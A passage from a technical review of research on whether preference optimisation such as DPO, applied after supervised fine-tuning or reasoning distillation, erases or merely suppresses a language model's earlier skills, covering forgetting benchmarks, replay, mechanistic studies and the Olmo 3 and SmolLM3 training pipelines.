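One reason is that, in the runs with SFT first, DPO used the original model as its reference instead of a copy of the SFT model. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the model lags behind its reference, as it does with a stronger reference model. DPO therefore corrected the model most strongly where SFT had moved it in the wrong direction.

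The preference data also included about 75,000 general pairs covering chat, reasoning and programming, so DPO may have retaught some of what SFT had damaged. The training settings list an "RPO α" of 0.2 without explaining it. Common training software uses that name for the strength of a retention term. If it means the same here, the results come from DPO with some extra protection for the chosen responses.

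Other kinds of later training can repair SFT damage too. Developers of open models have used preference pairs to repair missing reasoning traces, and Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found a similar recovery with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on worked mathematical reasoning and tracked its average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics, including science questions, instruction following and safety. The score peaked at 55.3 early in SFT, fell to 51.1 by the end and rose to 54.6 after reinforcement learning. In a card game that required arithmetic, reinforcement learning restored performance only when it started from a middle range of SFT checkpoints, where the model gave enough right and wrong answers for the rewards to be informative.

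*MedLLM* (2026) reports that DPO itself repaired a small loss. Medical training lowered a 100-million-parameter model's MMLU score from 31.1 to 29.7, and DPO then raised it by 2.7 points. But random guessing on MMLU gives 25, so the model had little knowledge to lose or recover.

### Whether DPO simply learned less

A model that barely changed in training would forget almost nothing, so retention means little unless we also measure how much the model learned. Thede and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data with each method, which fixes the amount of training but not how much the model learns. For the main runs, they set the DPO learning rate to one-fifth of the SFT rate, aiming for similar performance in the domain.

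On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the seven models on average learned at least as much from DPO as from SFT. Their average scores rose by 4.3% after DPO alone and 2.3% after SFT alone. However, these figures come from the main runs. The matched comparison used one learning rate for both methods, so its two averages may reflect different amounts of learning.

A smaller experiment in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) supports DPO on both counts. It trained DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, to help people reframe negative explanations of events, using either DPO or SFT on the chosen responses alone. A judge model rated coherence at 4.73 before training, 4.54 after SFT and 4.82 after DPO. DPO also improved the other three measures, such as coping, three to five times as much as SFT did. But the coherence rating doesn't measure problem-solving ability, and both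 methods used the same settings, which might have suited one better than the other.

Training settings can greatly affect how much earlier ability a model keeps. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Two combinations of learning rate and batch size scored within about one point of each other on the new task, but the gentler one preserved 9.3 more points on earlier abilities. On chemistry questions, choosing settings only for the best new-task score gained 2.2 points but lost another 7.1 points of earlier ability.

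A single SFT recipe can therefore make SFT look more damaging than it has to be. Thede and colleagues already used a low learning rate, so an even lower one might have taught their models too little to be useful. A fairer test would run each method at many settings and compare how much models forget after learning the same amount. Joshi and colleagues list DPO among the methods that still need such a test.

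Thede and colleagues found little forgetting after DPO on fixed preference data. This also seems to conflict with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which links retention to training on the model's own answers.

### Whether the newly taught skills survived

Recovery towards the original model could undo what SFT had just taught. An appendix to Thede and colleagues' study has the data to check this. The table shows percentage changes from the original model on LegalBench and two medical tests. In the health advice test, models labelled text as strong, weak or no advice. In the PubMed test, they labelled the type of causal relationship a passage described.

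| Model | LegalBench, SFT | LegalBench, SFT then DPO | Health advice, SFT | Health advice, SFT then DPO | PubMed, SFT | PubMed, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B | −0.7 | −0.8 | +7.5 | +9.2 | +40.0 | +52.0 |
| Qwen 14B | +1.2 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +14.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen 4B | +3.2 | +7.5 | −10.6 | −7.6 | +25.0 | +25.0 |
| Llama 70B | 0.0 | +4.0 | +140.3 | +139.1 | +34.2 | +26.3 |
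| Llama 8B | +9.6 | +18.9 | −33.8 | +35.3 | +17.5 | −49.2 |
| Gemma 12B | +1.5 | +1.3 | +4.0 | +3.6 | +63.6 | +63.6 |
| Gemma 4B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +3.6 | +4.1 | +349.8 | +341.5 |

Every model with legal gains kept them after DPO, and in three models DPO added several points. However, the preference data contained about 51,000 legal pairs, so DPO continued the models' legal training.

The medical results are more mixed. The SFT data had included both kinds of labelling, whereas the preference pairs came from answers to patients' questions. Health advice scores held steady or improved, but PubMed scores fell in four of the seven models. Llama 8B lost 57% of its post-SFT score and ended far below the original model. This resembles the loss of routing in Yuan's experiment, although the health advice results show that a skill can also survive when the preference data does not train it directly.

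Gemma 4B's 349.8% gain on PubMed is possible only if it originally scored 22% or less, which is worse than choosing among the four labels at random. Some of the PubMed changes may therefore reflect how the models used the labels rather than how well they understood the passages.

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested retention when SFT and DPO train a model on the same task. They taught medical tasks to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT, then ran DPO using the SFT answers as the chosen responses. Physicians graded the models' answers to open-ended exam questions about diagnosis and treatment. Llama's accuracy rose from 7% to 28% after SFT and to 36% after DPO, and Mistral's rose from 22% to 33% and then to 40%.

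On a simpler task, identifying descriptions of urinary tract infections, SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score of 1. DPO left Mistral's score at 0.97 and lowered Llama's from 0.98 to 0.95. The drop was not statistically significant, but 200 test cases are too few to rule out a small real loss. The study also had no run with extra SFT in place of DPO, so the gains in clinical reasoning may partly come from more training on the same questions. Even so, the results show that DPO can preserve and extend a recently taught skill when its data covers that skill.

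Preference data that covers the same task may not preserve an earlier skill if it rewards something that competes with that skill. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026) used SFT to adapt a translation model to crisis communication, then DPO to make its output easier to read. Readability improved, but BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 0.39 to 0.21. Simpler wording lowers BLEU even when the translation is correct. COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, fell less, from 0.87 to 0.82.

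Other apparent losses after DPO come from the grading program. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that the share of answers a strict program could not read rose from 2.8% before DPO to 13.2% after, because the model had started introducing its answers differently. With a program that recognised equivalent wording, the share rose only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Storing facts and eliciting them

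Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, argue that preference optimisation mostly changes how reliably a model gives the facts it has stored. They split accuracy on a fact into two parts:

probability of a correct answer = probability that the model has stored the fact × probability that it gives the fact when asked, if stored.

For example, a model that has stored 90% of a set of facts and gives 80% of those when asked will answer 72% of questions correctly. If preference optimisation raises the 80% to 95%, accuracy rises to 85.5% without the model learning any new facts. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore store facts through continued pretraining (ordinary next-token training on new documents) and use preference optimisation to elicit them.

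Each of their preference pairs had a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In an experiment on 265 articles, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed only in style, such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO makes these correct answers less likely, along with the wrong ones. Style-debiased DPO reverses the preference in such pairs, so the model's own correct answer becomes more likely.

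If p is the share of pairs with a factually wrong rejected answer, the reversed pairs get a weight of p/(1 − p). With p = 1/3, one-third of the pairs push towards the style of the reference answers at full strength, while two-thirds push away from it at half strength, so the two effects cancel. They cancel exactly only on average at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

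The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct in this experiment. The general average covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K.

| | Original model | After continued pretraining | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the articles | 41.2 | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| General average | 65.8 | 59.5 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 53.1 | 51.1 |

The preference stage lowered the general average by only 0.8 points (0.008 on the study's scale from 0 to 1), compared with 6.3 points for continued pretraining. This small drop supports the claim that DPO adds little damage, but the preference stage did not repair the much larger loss in arithmetic. In a second experiment, on facts that change over time, the preference stage lowered the general average by 1.3 points and the GSM8K score by 4.4 points.

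That second experiment also shows that good scores on general benchmarks do not guarantee that a model can still use what the previous stage taught it. Yamamoto and Kawahara taught models old and new versions of 8,819 facts, such as which club a footballer played for in different years. Ordinary DPO then reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these facts from 88.5% to 73.8%, whereas the style-debiased version raised it to 98.2%. With Qwen3 8B, ordinary DPO reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 48.5%, even though the model's average on general benchmarks rose from 67.3% to 68.2%.

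Style-debiased DPO also caused some losses. When questions about new facts specified a date, Qwen3 gained 725 correct answers but lost 1,001. In 72% of the lost cases, it gave an answer that belonged to a different set of facts.

Yamamoto and Kawahara offer a theoretical reason to expect stored knowledge to survive. If the amount stored depends only on the model's output probabilities and changes smoothly with them, then

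change in the share of facts stored ≤ L · √(KL / 2),

where KL is the divergence from the reference policy and L measures how sensitive storage is to changes in output. With L = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.5 allows up to 50. The bound is therefore useful only if the model stays very close to the reference. In the article experiment, doubling the learning rate made accuracy fall by about six points between the best checkpoint and the end of training, for both ordinary and style-debiased DPO.

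### Replaying earlier data

Both of Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments also used replay, mixing earlier or general data into later training to prevent forgetting. General chat pairs made up nearly half of the preference data in the article experiment and about a tenth in the other. Neither experiment included a run without these pairs, so there is no way to tell how much of the stability came from replay and how much from the frozen reference policy.

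Replay does not always help. When Thede and colleagues removed the general data from their legal training sets, forgetting increased for some abilities and decreased for others. This may be because the general data came from public datasets, so training on it could also change the models' behaviour.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that the kind of replay loss matters. They trained models with

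total loss = loss on the new data + λ · loss on the replay data,

where λ sets the strength of replay. In one version, the replay loss was the ordinary next-token loss. In the other, it was the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model only had to keep its earlier predictions on the replayed text.

They tested both versions while teaching Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. The KL version almost eliminated losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well with text the model had generated and with another project's pretraining data. The next-token version increased forgetting when it used the other project's data, probably because the model had to learn unfamiliar text.

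A model can supply its own replay data, which is useful when developers do not have the original training set. Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it generated text resembling research papers, stories and computer code. To protect distilled reasoning during DPO, developers would probably need to give the fine-tuned model mathematics problems and replay its worked solutions, although Marek and colleagues did not test replay with DPO.

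Shen and colleagues used a related safeguard in reinforcement learning, replaying answers that had earlier earned a reward. Models trained this way kept more of their ability to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, then trained it on Spanish with a KL penalty to protect its English. The model could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. A model of the same size with far less pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse in English.

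## The case that earlier skills are redirected and not removed

Yamamoto and Kawahara distinguish between storing a fact and stating it when asked, and the third view applies the same distinction to skills. If this view is right, a small change to the network or a little retraining should restore a missing skill. Researchers first tested this prediction on a behaviour that developers wanted to suppress.

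### How DPO suppressed toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small early language model with 24 layers. Each layer has 4,096 neurons that read the hidden embedding of the text so far and add something to it. One neuron's contribution is

f(x · k) · v,

where x is the hidden embedding, k and v are the neuron's own weights, and f is a function that is close to zero for negative inputs. So k determines when the neuron is active, and v determines what it adds.

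To find the neurons behind toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the hidden embedding. Using 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not, the probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out comments. They then picked the 128 neurons whose vector v most resembled the probe's weights. The neurons they inspected made insults and swear words more likely.

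Next, they ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights barely changed, and every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic neurons kept nearly the same weights but were less active.

A toy case with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose a toxic neuron has k = (1, −1) and the hidden embedding is (2, 1). Their dot product is 1, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers shift the embedding to (1.4, 1.6), the dot product becomes −0.2 and the neuron adds almost nothing, although its own weights are unchanged. DPO produced this kind of shift through tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues concluded that it had bypassed the toxic neurons without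 removing them. In support of this, a small edit to the trained network restored toxicity to its original level without retraining.

Later work found that the bypass was only part of the mechanism. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined four models with up to 8 billion weights. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced the toxic signal, and the others increased it. The v weights again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions, so the components that produced toxic text were probably still there. But a redirection spread over the whole network is harder to locate and reverse than one that depends on a few neurons.

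Toxicity is also a favourable case for this view, because the models had learned it from vast amounts of pretraining text and the preference pairs targeted it directly. A skill that a model learned in a short SFT stage and stopped showing as a side effect of preference optimisation might not be preserved as well.

### Wrappers around earlier skills

Ordinary fine-tuning can hide a skill in a similar way. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small models whose skills they could control. One model learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*, using strings in which *b* always appeared one more time than *a*. In "abbab", for example, *a* appears twice and *b* three times. A model that can count *a* can therefore get the right answer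 by adding one.

In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a model that had rarely practised counting b in pretraining learned a shortcut during fine-tuning and became much worse at counting a when asked. After gentle fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a and made it worse at counting b. Jain and colleagues call such a thin layer of change a "wrapper". The model still performs the old computation, but fine-tuning has changed what it does with the result.

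The old skill was less well preserved at higher learning rates. When fine-tuning used one-hundredth of the pretraining rate, a linear probe could still read the count of a from inside the model. At one-tenth, the probe became less accurate in the setting where b had been rare. The higher rate had evidently altered part of the old computation as well as how the model used it.

The wrapper occupied a few neurons, whereas DPO made tiny, widespread changes to GPT-2. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from DPO's KL constraint, which discourages drastic changes and is absent from ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test this, and the two studies used different models and tasks. The constraint also applies to the probabilities of responses, so it restricts the weights only indirectly.

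### A direction measured before DPO

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, identified the machinery for context grounding before training and then followed it through DPO. Context grounding means following a passage in the prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorised. For example, if the passage says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a grounded model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is.

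They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and sorted its answers by whether they followed the passage or the model's memory. They defined a "grounding direction" as the difference between the two groups' average hidden embeddings at layer 21 of 28. They then ran DPO on 4,500 preference pairs for context grounding. Among answers that clearly followed one source, the share that followed the passage rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first 160 of 800 steps, and ended at 96.1%. They measured the direction again at five checkpoints, and its cosine similarity with the original never fell below 0.968, an angle of less than 15 degrees.

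A direction can stay the same without influencing the answers, so Gupta and Gupta also intervened on it. The table shows how often each version followed the passage on 137 questions that the original model could answer from memory.

| Version | Followed the passage |
|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7% |
| Original model with the direction added | 56.9% |
| Model after DPO | 75.9% |

Adding the direction recovered 10.2 of DPO's 29.2 points, or 35%, without training. Adding more of it recovered 40% but changed the model's other predictions by more than a limit used in earlier work. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

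Subtracting the direction from the DPO model cut the share of answers that followed the passage to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction. Some of this drop came from a rise in answers that did not clearly follow either source, which made up 41% instead of 27%. The original and DPO models also shared seven of their eight most important attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. A comparable task that tested recall from memory shared none of them.

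This is good evidence that DPO achieved much of its gain by making greater use of mechanisms the model already had. However, one direction accounts for only about a third of the gain, and Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that DPO may have added new computation that they did not measure. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the existing mechanisms could have come from either pretraining or SFT.

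The study is less informative about skills that decline, because Gupta and Gupta did not test whether the lost performance was recoverable. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the 1.5-billion-weight model's score did not change after DPO. But the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights fell from 56.6 to 53.6, and that of a similarly sized Llama model fell by 9.5 points.

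Their results also weaken the argument from small weight changes. Across ten trained models, the size of the weight change did not reliably predict the change in behaviour. The two SFT control runs changed the weights more than the two DPO runs, even though DPO had the larger effect on grounding. The high cosine similarities in the toxicity studies are therefore not enough to show that a skill has survived.

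### Solving the same problems more reliably

If preference optimisation mostly changes how a model uses its skills, it might make the model more consistent without greatly changing which problems it can solve. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for distilled reasoning in *Sequent-Prover*. Their models translate a problem into formal logic, use the program Z3 to check whether the resulting statements can all be true together, and revise their work in response.

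Ganguly and colleagues took example solutions from a stronger model and used for SFT those that reached the right answer with a meaningful formal check. For DPO, they paired solutions of this kind with failed or poorly supported ones, and used a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, which attempted each of 7,254 problems four times.

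| | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| After SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| After DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

The SFT and DPO versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version also solved 25 that the SFT version never solved, the SFT version solved 8 that the DPO version never solved, and neither solved the last 8. The model could therefore still solve almost all the problems it could solve before DPO, and DPO made it more reliable.

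A model can become much more reliable even when the range of problems it can solve in several attempts hardly changes. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 60% to 90% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts rises only from 97% to almost 100%, while its chance of succeeding all four times rises from 13% to 66%.

However, the near-perfect overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The original model had already solved 97% of the problems at least once, and many of them are multiple choice. Four random guesses at a four-option question have a 68% chance of including the right answer.

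A harder set of 1,000 held-out problems left more room for improvement. The SFT version solved 71.5% of them in at least one of four attempts and 40.9% in all four, while the DPO version solved 71.8% and 43.9%. Continuing SFT with the same amount of computation gave 70.0% and 44.0%, so the gain in reliability did not depend on DPO. Both stages trained the same skill, so the experiment shows that distilled reasoning can survive DPO on closely related data, but it doesn't test what happens when the preference data leaves that reasoning out.

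### Telling disuse from removal

A skill that no longer appears by default is effectively lost to users, even if the weights still encode it. Someone who asks for help with a proof can't edit neurons and may not know which prompt would bring the old reasoning back. Whether the skill was redirected or removed matters more to developers, who may be able to restore a redirected skill with a better prompt or brief retraining but would have to teach a removed one again.

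The test that separates the two is relearning, with a model that never had the skill as the comparison. Both models train on the same new examples. If the one that once had the skill improves much faster, some of it must have survived. Psychologists have long used the same logic for human memory. Palit and colleagues trace the distinction between stored and accessible information back to work by Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, and researchers had found similar "savings" in neural networks by the 1980s. One way to express the saving is

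1 − (steps needed to relearn the skill) / (steps needed to learn it for the first time).

In the counting task, Jain and colleagues' model relearned to count the letter a in about 3,000 steps in the least favourable setting. That was a third fewer than the roughly 4,500 steps needed by a model that had only ever counted b. When the first model had been trained often on both letters, it needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

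They also ran the test on models that wrote short children's stories. One model had learned to include plot twists and was then fine-tuned to leave them out. The control had never been trained on stories with twists before this test. The table shows the share of each model's stories that had a twist as both were trained on stories with twists.

| Training steps | Had learned twists before | Had never learned twists |
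|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Before retraining, the two models looked the same. The difference appeared within 30 steps and had disappeared by 3,000, so a researcher who checked only the end of training would have missed it. The percentages are rough. Nearly all figures in the full results are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each is based on just 16 stories.

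Because a capable model may learn a new method quickly, tests of distilled reasoning need a control model that goes through the same preference stage without the earlier distillation. Without that control, the routing loss in Yuan's experiment remains ambiguous. Merging a model with an earlier checkpoint cannot replace it, because merging restores some of the old weights.

Whether a suppressed skill returns also depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a case in which training on text about the same topic restored none of a model's suppressed knowledge, even after many steps, while text with a similar sentence structure restored it after a few updates. Failure to recover a skill with one dataset therefore doesn't prove that the skill is gone.

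### Knowledge from a short fine-tuning stage

Most of these recovered skills came from pretraining, which reinforces them over a long period. Knowledge from a few passes of fine-tuning might be shallower and easier to erase, so it needs a separate test.

In a small experiment, Kaleem (2026, *Compared to What?*) taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of invented people in three or four passes over the data. Kaleem then suppressed 48 of these facts with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of DPO that only makes responses less likely. A control model learned the other facts but never these 48.

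After NPO, the models gave the correct city about as rarely as the control did. Linear probes also detected little or no more trace of the facts in these models than in the control. Kaleem then retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half, as in Zheng and colleagues' test. Any improvement beyond the control's therefore had to come from surviving memory.

The NPO models improved more than the control. In comparisons between one person's gain in an NPO model and one person's gain in the control, the NPO gain was larger 58% to 69% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. As a benchmark, Kaleem also suppressed the facts in models with frozen lower layers, which guaranteed that those layers still encoded the facts. The gain in those models was larger 65% to 80% of the time.

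Facts from a brief fine-tuning stage can therefore partly survive even a loss designed to suppress them. But the difference was modest for some models, and Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one control, so it is unclear how much two untaught models would differ by chance. A birth city is also a single token, while a reasoning trace depends on many steps working together. The result makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that distilled reasoning survives in the same way.

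The disagreement between the tests is useful because it can show that a model no longer holds knowledge in a usable form but hasn't lost it completely. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to their earlier values even when a probe can no longer read the fact from the hidden embedding.

### How long a disused skill survives

A skill that training has only hidden can still disappear if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on an artificial grammar with six ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three. The model quickly stopped producing the other three. It could still interpret them in a prompt, but that ability also declined after orders of magnitude more training steps.

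The proposed explanation for why preference optimisation suppresses a behaviour before it damages the underlying mechanism is that the weights move differently in each case. A consistent gradient pushes a weight in the same direction at every step, so after t steps at learning rate η it has moved a distance proportional to η · t. Random variation between batches pushes the weight back and forth, so the typical distance grows only as η · √t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under a consistent gradient and 1/η² under random variation. Halving the learning rate should double the time it takes to suppress a behaviour but quadruple the time before random drift damages the mechanism behind it. Runs at three learning rates matched this prediction.

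In a similar sequence, a model trained on English and French stopped writing good French before step 100 of further training on English alone, although its internal representation of French broke down only later. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers added French text back before that breakdown, but relearned it much less easily if they added it afterwards. The relearning test can therefore detect when a skill is lost as well as when it survives.

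Luo and colleagues studied only SFT, so these step counts don't carry over to DPO, but their results suggest that a short preference stage with a low learning rate is more likely to leave earlier skills intact than a long one with a high rate. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values, which DPO's frozen reference does not do directly, also slowed or prevented the drift.

A hidden skill may also stay hidden for as long as the change that hides it remains useful. Palit and colleagues found that old facts stayed inaccessible when the shift that displaced them kept helping the model learn new ones. By the same logic, if a habit of answering briefly keeps lowering the preference loss, further preference training would not push the model back towards long reasoning.

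In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) used DPO to train models from three families, each with about 7 billion weights, across a wide range of β. Exposure to a high β caused losses in capability that remained after β was lowered. DPO may have erased part of the skill, but the skill could also have stayed suppressed, because more preference training with a lower β doesn't necessarily give the model any practice in what it has lost. Retraining these models alongside one that had never had the skill would help distinguish the two explanations.

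## Open training pipelines that distil reasoning first

Several developers of open models have distilled reasoning into a model and then run preference optimisation on it. In the best-documented case, Olmo 3, most reasoning scores rose during the preference stage, so distilled reasoning can survive preference optimisation in a full-scale pipeline. However, the developers had built the preference pairs to improve reasoning, which made this a favourable test.

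### Olmo 3's preference pairs

The Olmo 3 Think models write a reasoning trace before each answer. They learned to do so from about 2.3 million SFT examples. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the traces. Ettinger and colleagues filtered this data heavily. For many programming problems, they ran the solutions against test cases and kept only those that passed.

They then built 200,000 preference pairs, each with a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which has about one-fiftieth as many weights. Both responses included reasoning traces. They did not use a judge to compare the responses, because they assumed that the larger model usually reasons better. About a third of the prompts came from mathematics, programming and science datasets, and most of the others covered chat, instruction following and general tasks.

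To test whether the rejected responses mattered, Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. In one run they continued SFT on the chosen responses alone, and in the other they applied DPO to pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks and four individual scores. AIME is a competition mathematics exam, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

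| | Average | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (wrote chosen responses) | 83.2 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (wrote rejected responses) | 35.1 | 11.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

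More SFT on the chosen responses lowered all ten scores for earlier skills, while DPO with the same chosen responses raised seven of them.

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen responses were worse than the data the model had already learned from, so imitating them weakened it. Qwen3-32B outscored the Olmo model on all ten benchmarks, so the reason can't be that Qwen was the weaker model. But Qwen's responses had been filtered less than the original SFT data, so they may have contained more mistakes. They may also have followed a different style of reasoning, which the Olmo model had to learn at the expense of its own.

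DPO can still learn from such responses because it trains on the difference between the two responses in each pair. Suppose the Olmo model checks 80% of its calculations, Qwen3-32B checks 70% and Qwen3-0.6B checks 20%. SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses pulls the model down towards 70%. In the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B's response is the better one and usually has more checking, so training favours checking and can push the model above 80%. Habits that the two Qwen models share largely cancel out. This is called delta learning because the quality of the difference, or delta, matters more than the quality of either response.

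The result also complicates the case for a retention term, because with pairs like these, a strong one could pull the model towards imitating text that lowers its scores.

### Olmo 3 before and after DPO

The next table shows scores for the released models. IFBench is a harder test of following precise instructions, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

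| | 32B, after SFT | 32B, after DPO | 7B, after SFT | 7B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 69.6 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| BBH | 88.8 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
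| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 |

Of the 17 test scores, 14 rose for the 32B model and 11 for the 7B model. The gains in competition mathematics and programming are the most relevant here, because reasoning distillation mainly taught those skills.

The 7B model's two-point drop on MATH is the clearest loss in distilled reasoning. Scores on this test normally vary by only about 0.25 points between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. It is also puzzling, since the same model improved on the harder AIME problems. The MATH score returned to 95.1 after reinforcement learning.

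Both models also became worse at following precise instructions. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues give a second pair of IFEval scores, 83.7 and 82.3, which would make the drop 1.4 points instead of 3.3. The preference data included prompts with precise instructions, but the pairing rule didn't check whether the chosen response obeyed them. The two Qwen models also differed less on IFEval than on the other nine benchmarks in the earlier experiment, so the pairs may have contained little useful contrast. The size of the gap doesn't explain everything, though, because the BBH score in that experiment fell by 1.1 points even though the Qwen models were 49 points apart.

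These are average scores, so they could hide problems that the models solved before DPO but not afterwards. Ganguly and colleagues counted such cases for their formal-logic models and found few. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 13 problems only after DPO and 8 only before it. The 27-billion-parameter version gained 7 and lost none.

### Reinforcement learning from each checkpoint

If DPO had improved Olmo 3's scores by making the model repeat the solutions it already produced most often, it might have left less variety for reinforcement learning to build on. Ettinger and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints. The average again covers ten benchmarks.

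| Training stages | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

The model that went through all three stages had the highest average. Before reinforcement learning, the DPO checkpoint led the SFT checkpoint by 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points to the DPO checkpoint and 1.8 to the SFT checkpoint, leaving a lead of 2.2 points. DPO therefore did not make reinforcement learning more effective on average, but it did not reduce the gains much either. Each final score comes from one evaluation run, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

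The drop in instruction following also disappeared after reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following precise instructions, and both versions finished above 82 on IFEval. This shows that the drop was easy to reverse, but the model may have relearned the skill rather than recovered it.

Ettinger and colleagues also let the SFT and DPO models try each AIME problem up to 32 times. The DPO model's answers were less varied, as the squeezing effect would predict, but it was still more likely to solve a problem at least once. DPO had therefore not raised the single-attempt score by giving up harder problems that the SFT model solved only occasionally. AIME has just 30 problems a year, so the test is narrow, but its result could easily have supported the erasure view.

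### SmolLM3 and anchored preference optimisation

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was trained on reasoning data before SFT. That training made four passes over 35 billion tokens, including traces from DeepSeek-R1. SFT then used answers with and without reasoning traces. For the preference stage, Hugging Face used an existing dataset for direct answers, and for reasoning it used response pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B.

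The preference stage used anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO. Both methods use the implicit reward r(y) = β · log [ p(y) / q(y) ], but DPO depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

A common version of APO scores each response separately against the reference:

σ( r(rejected) ) − σ( r(chosen) ).

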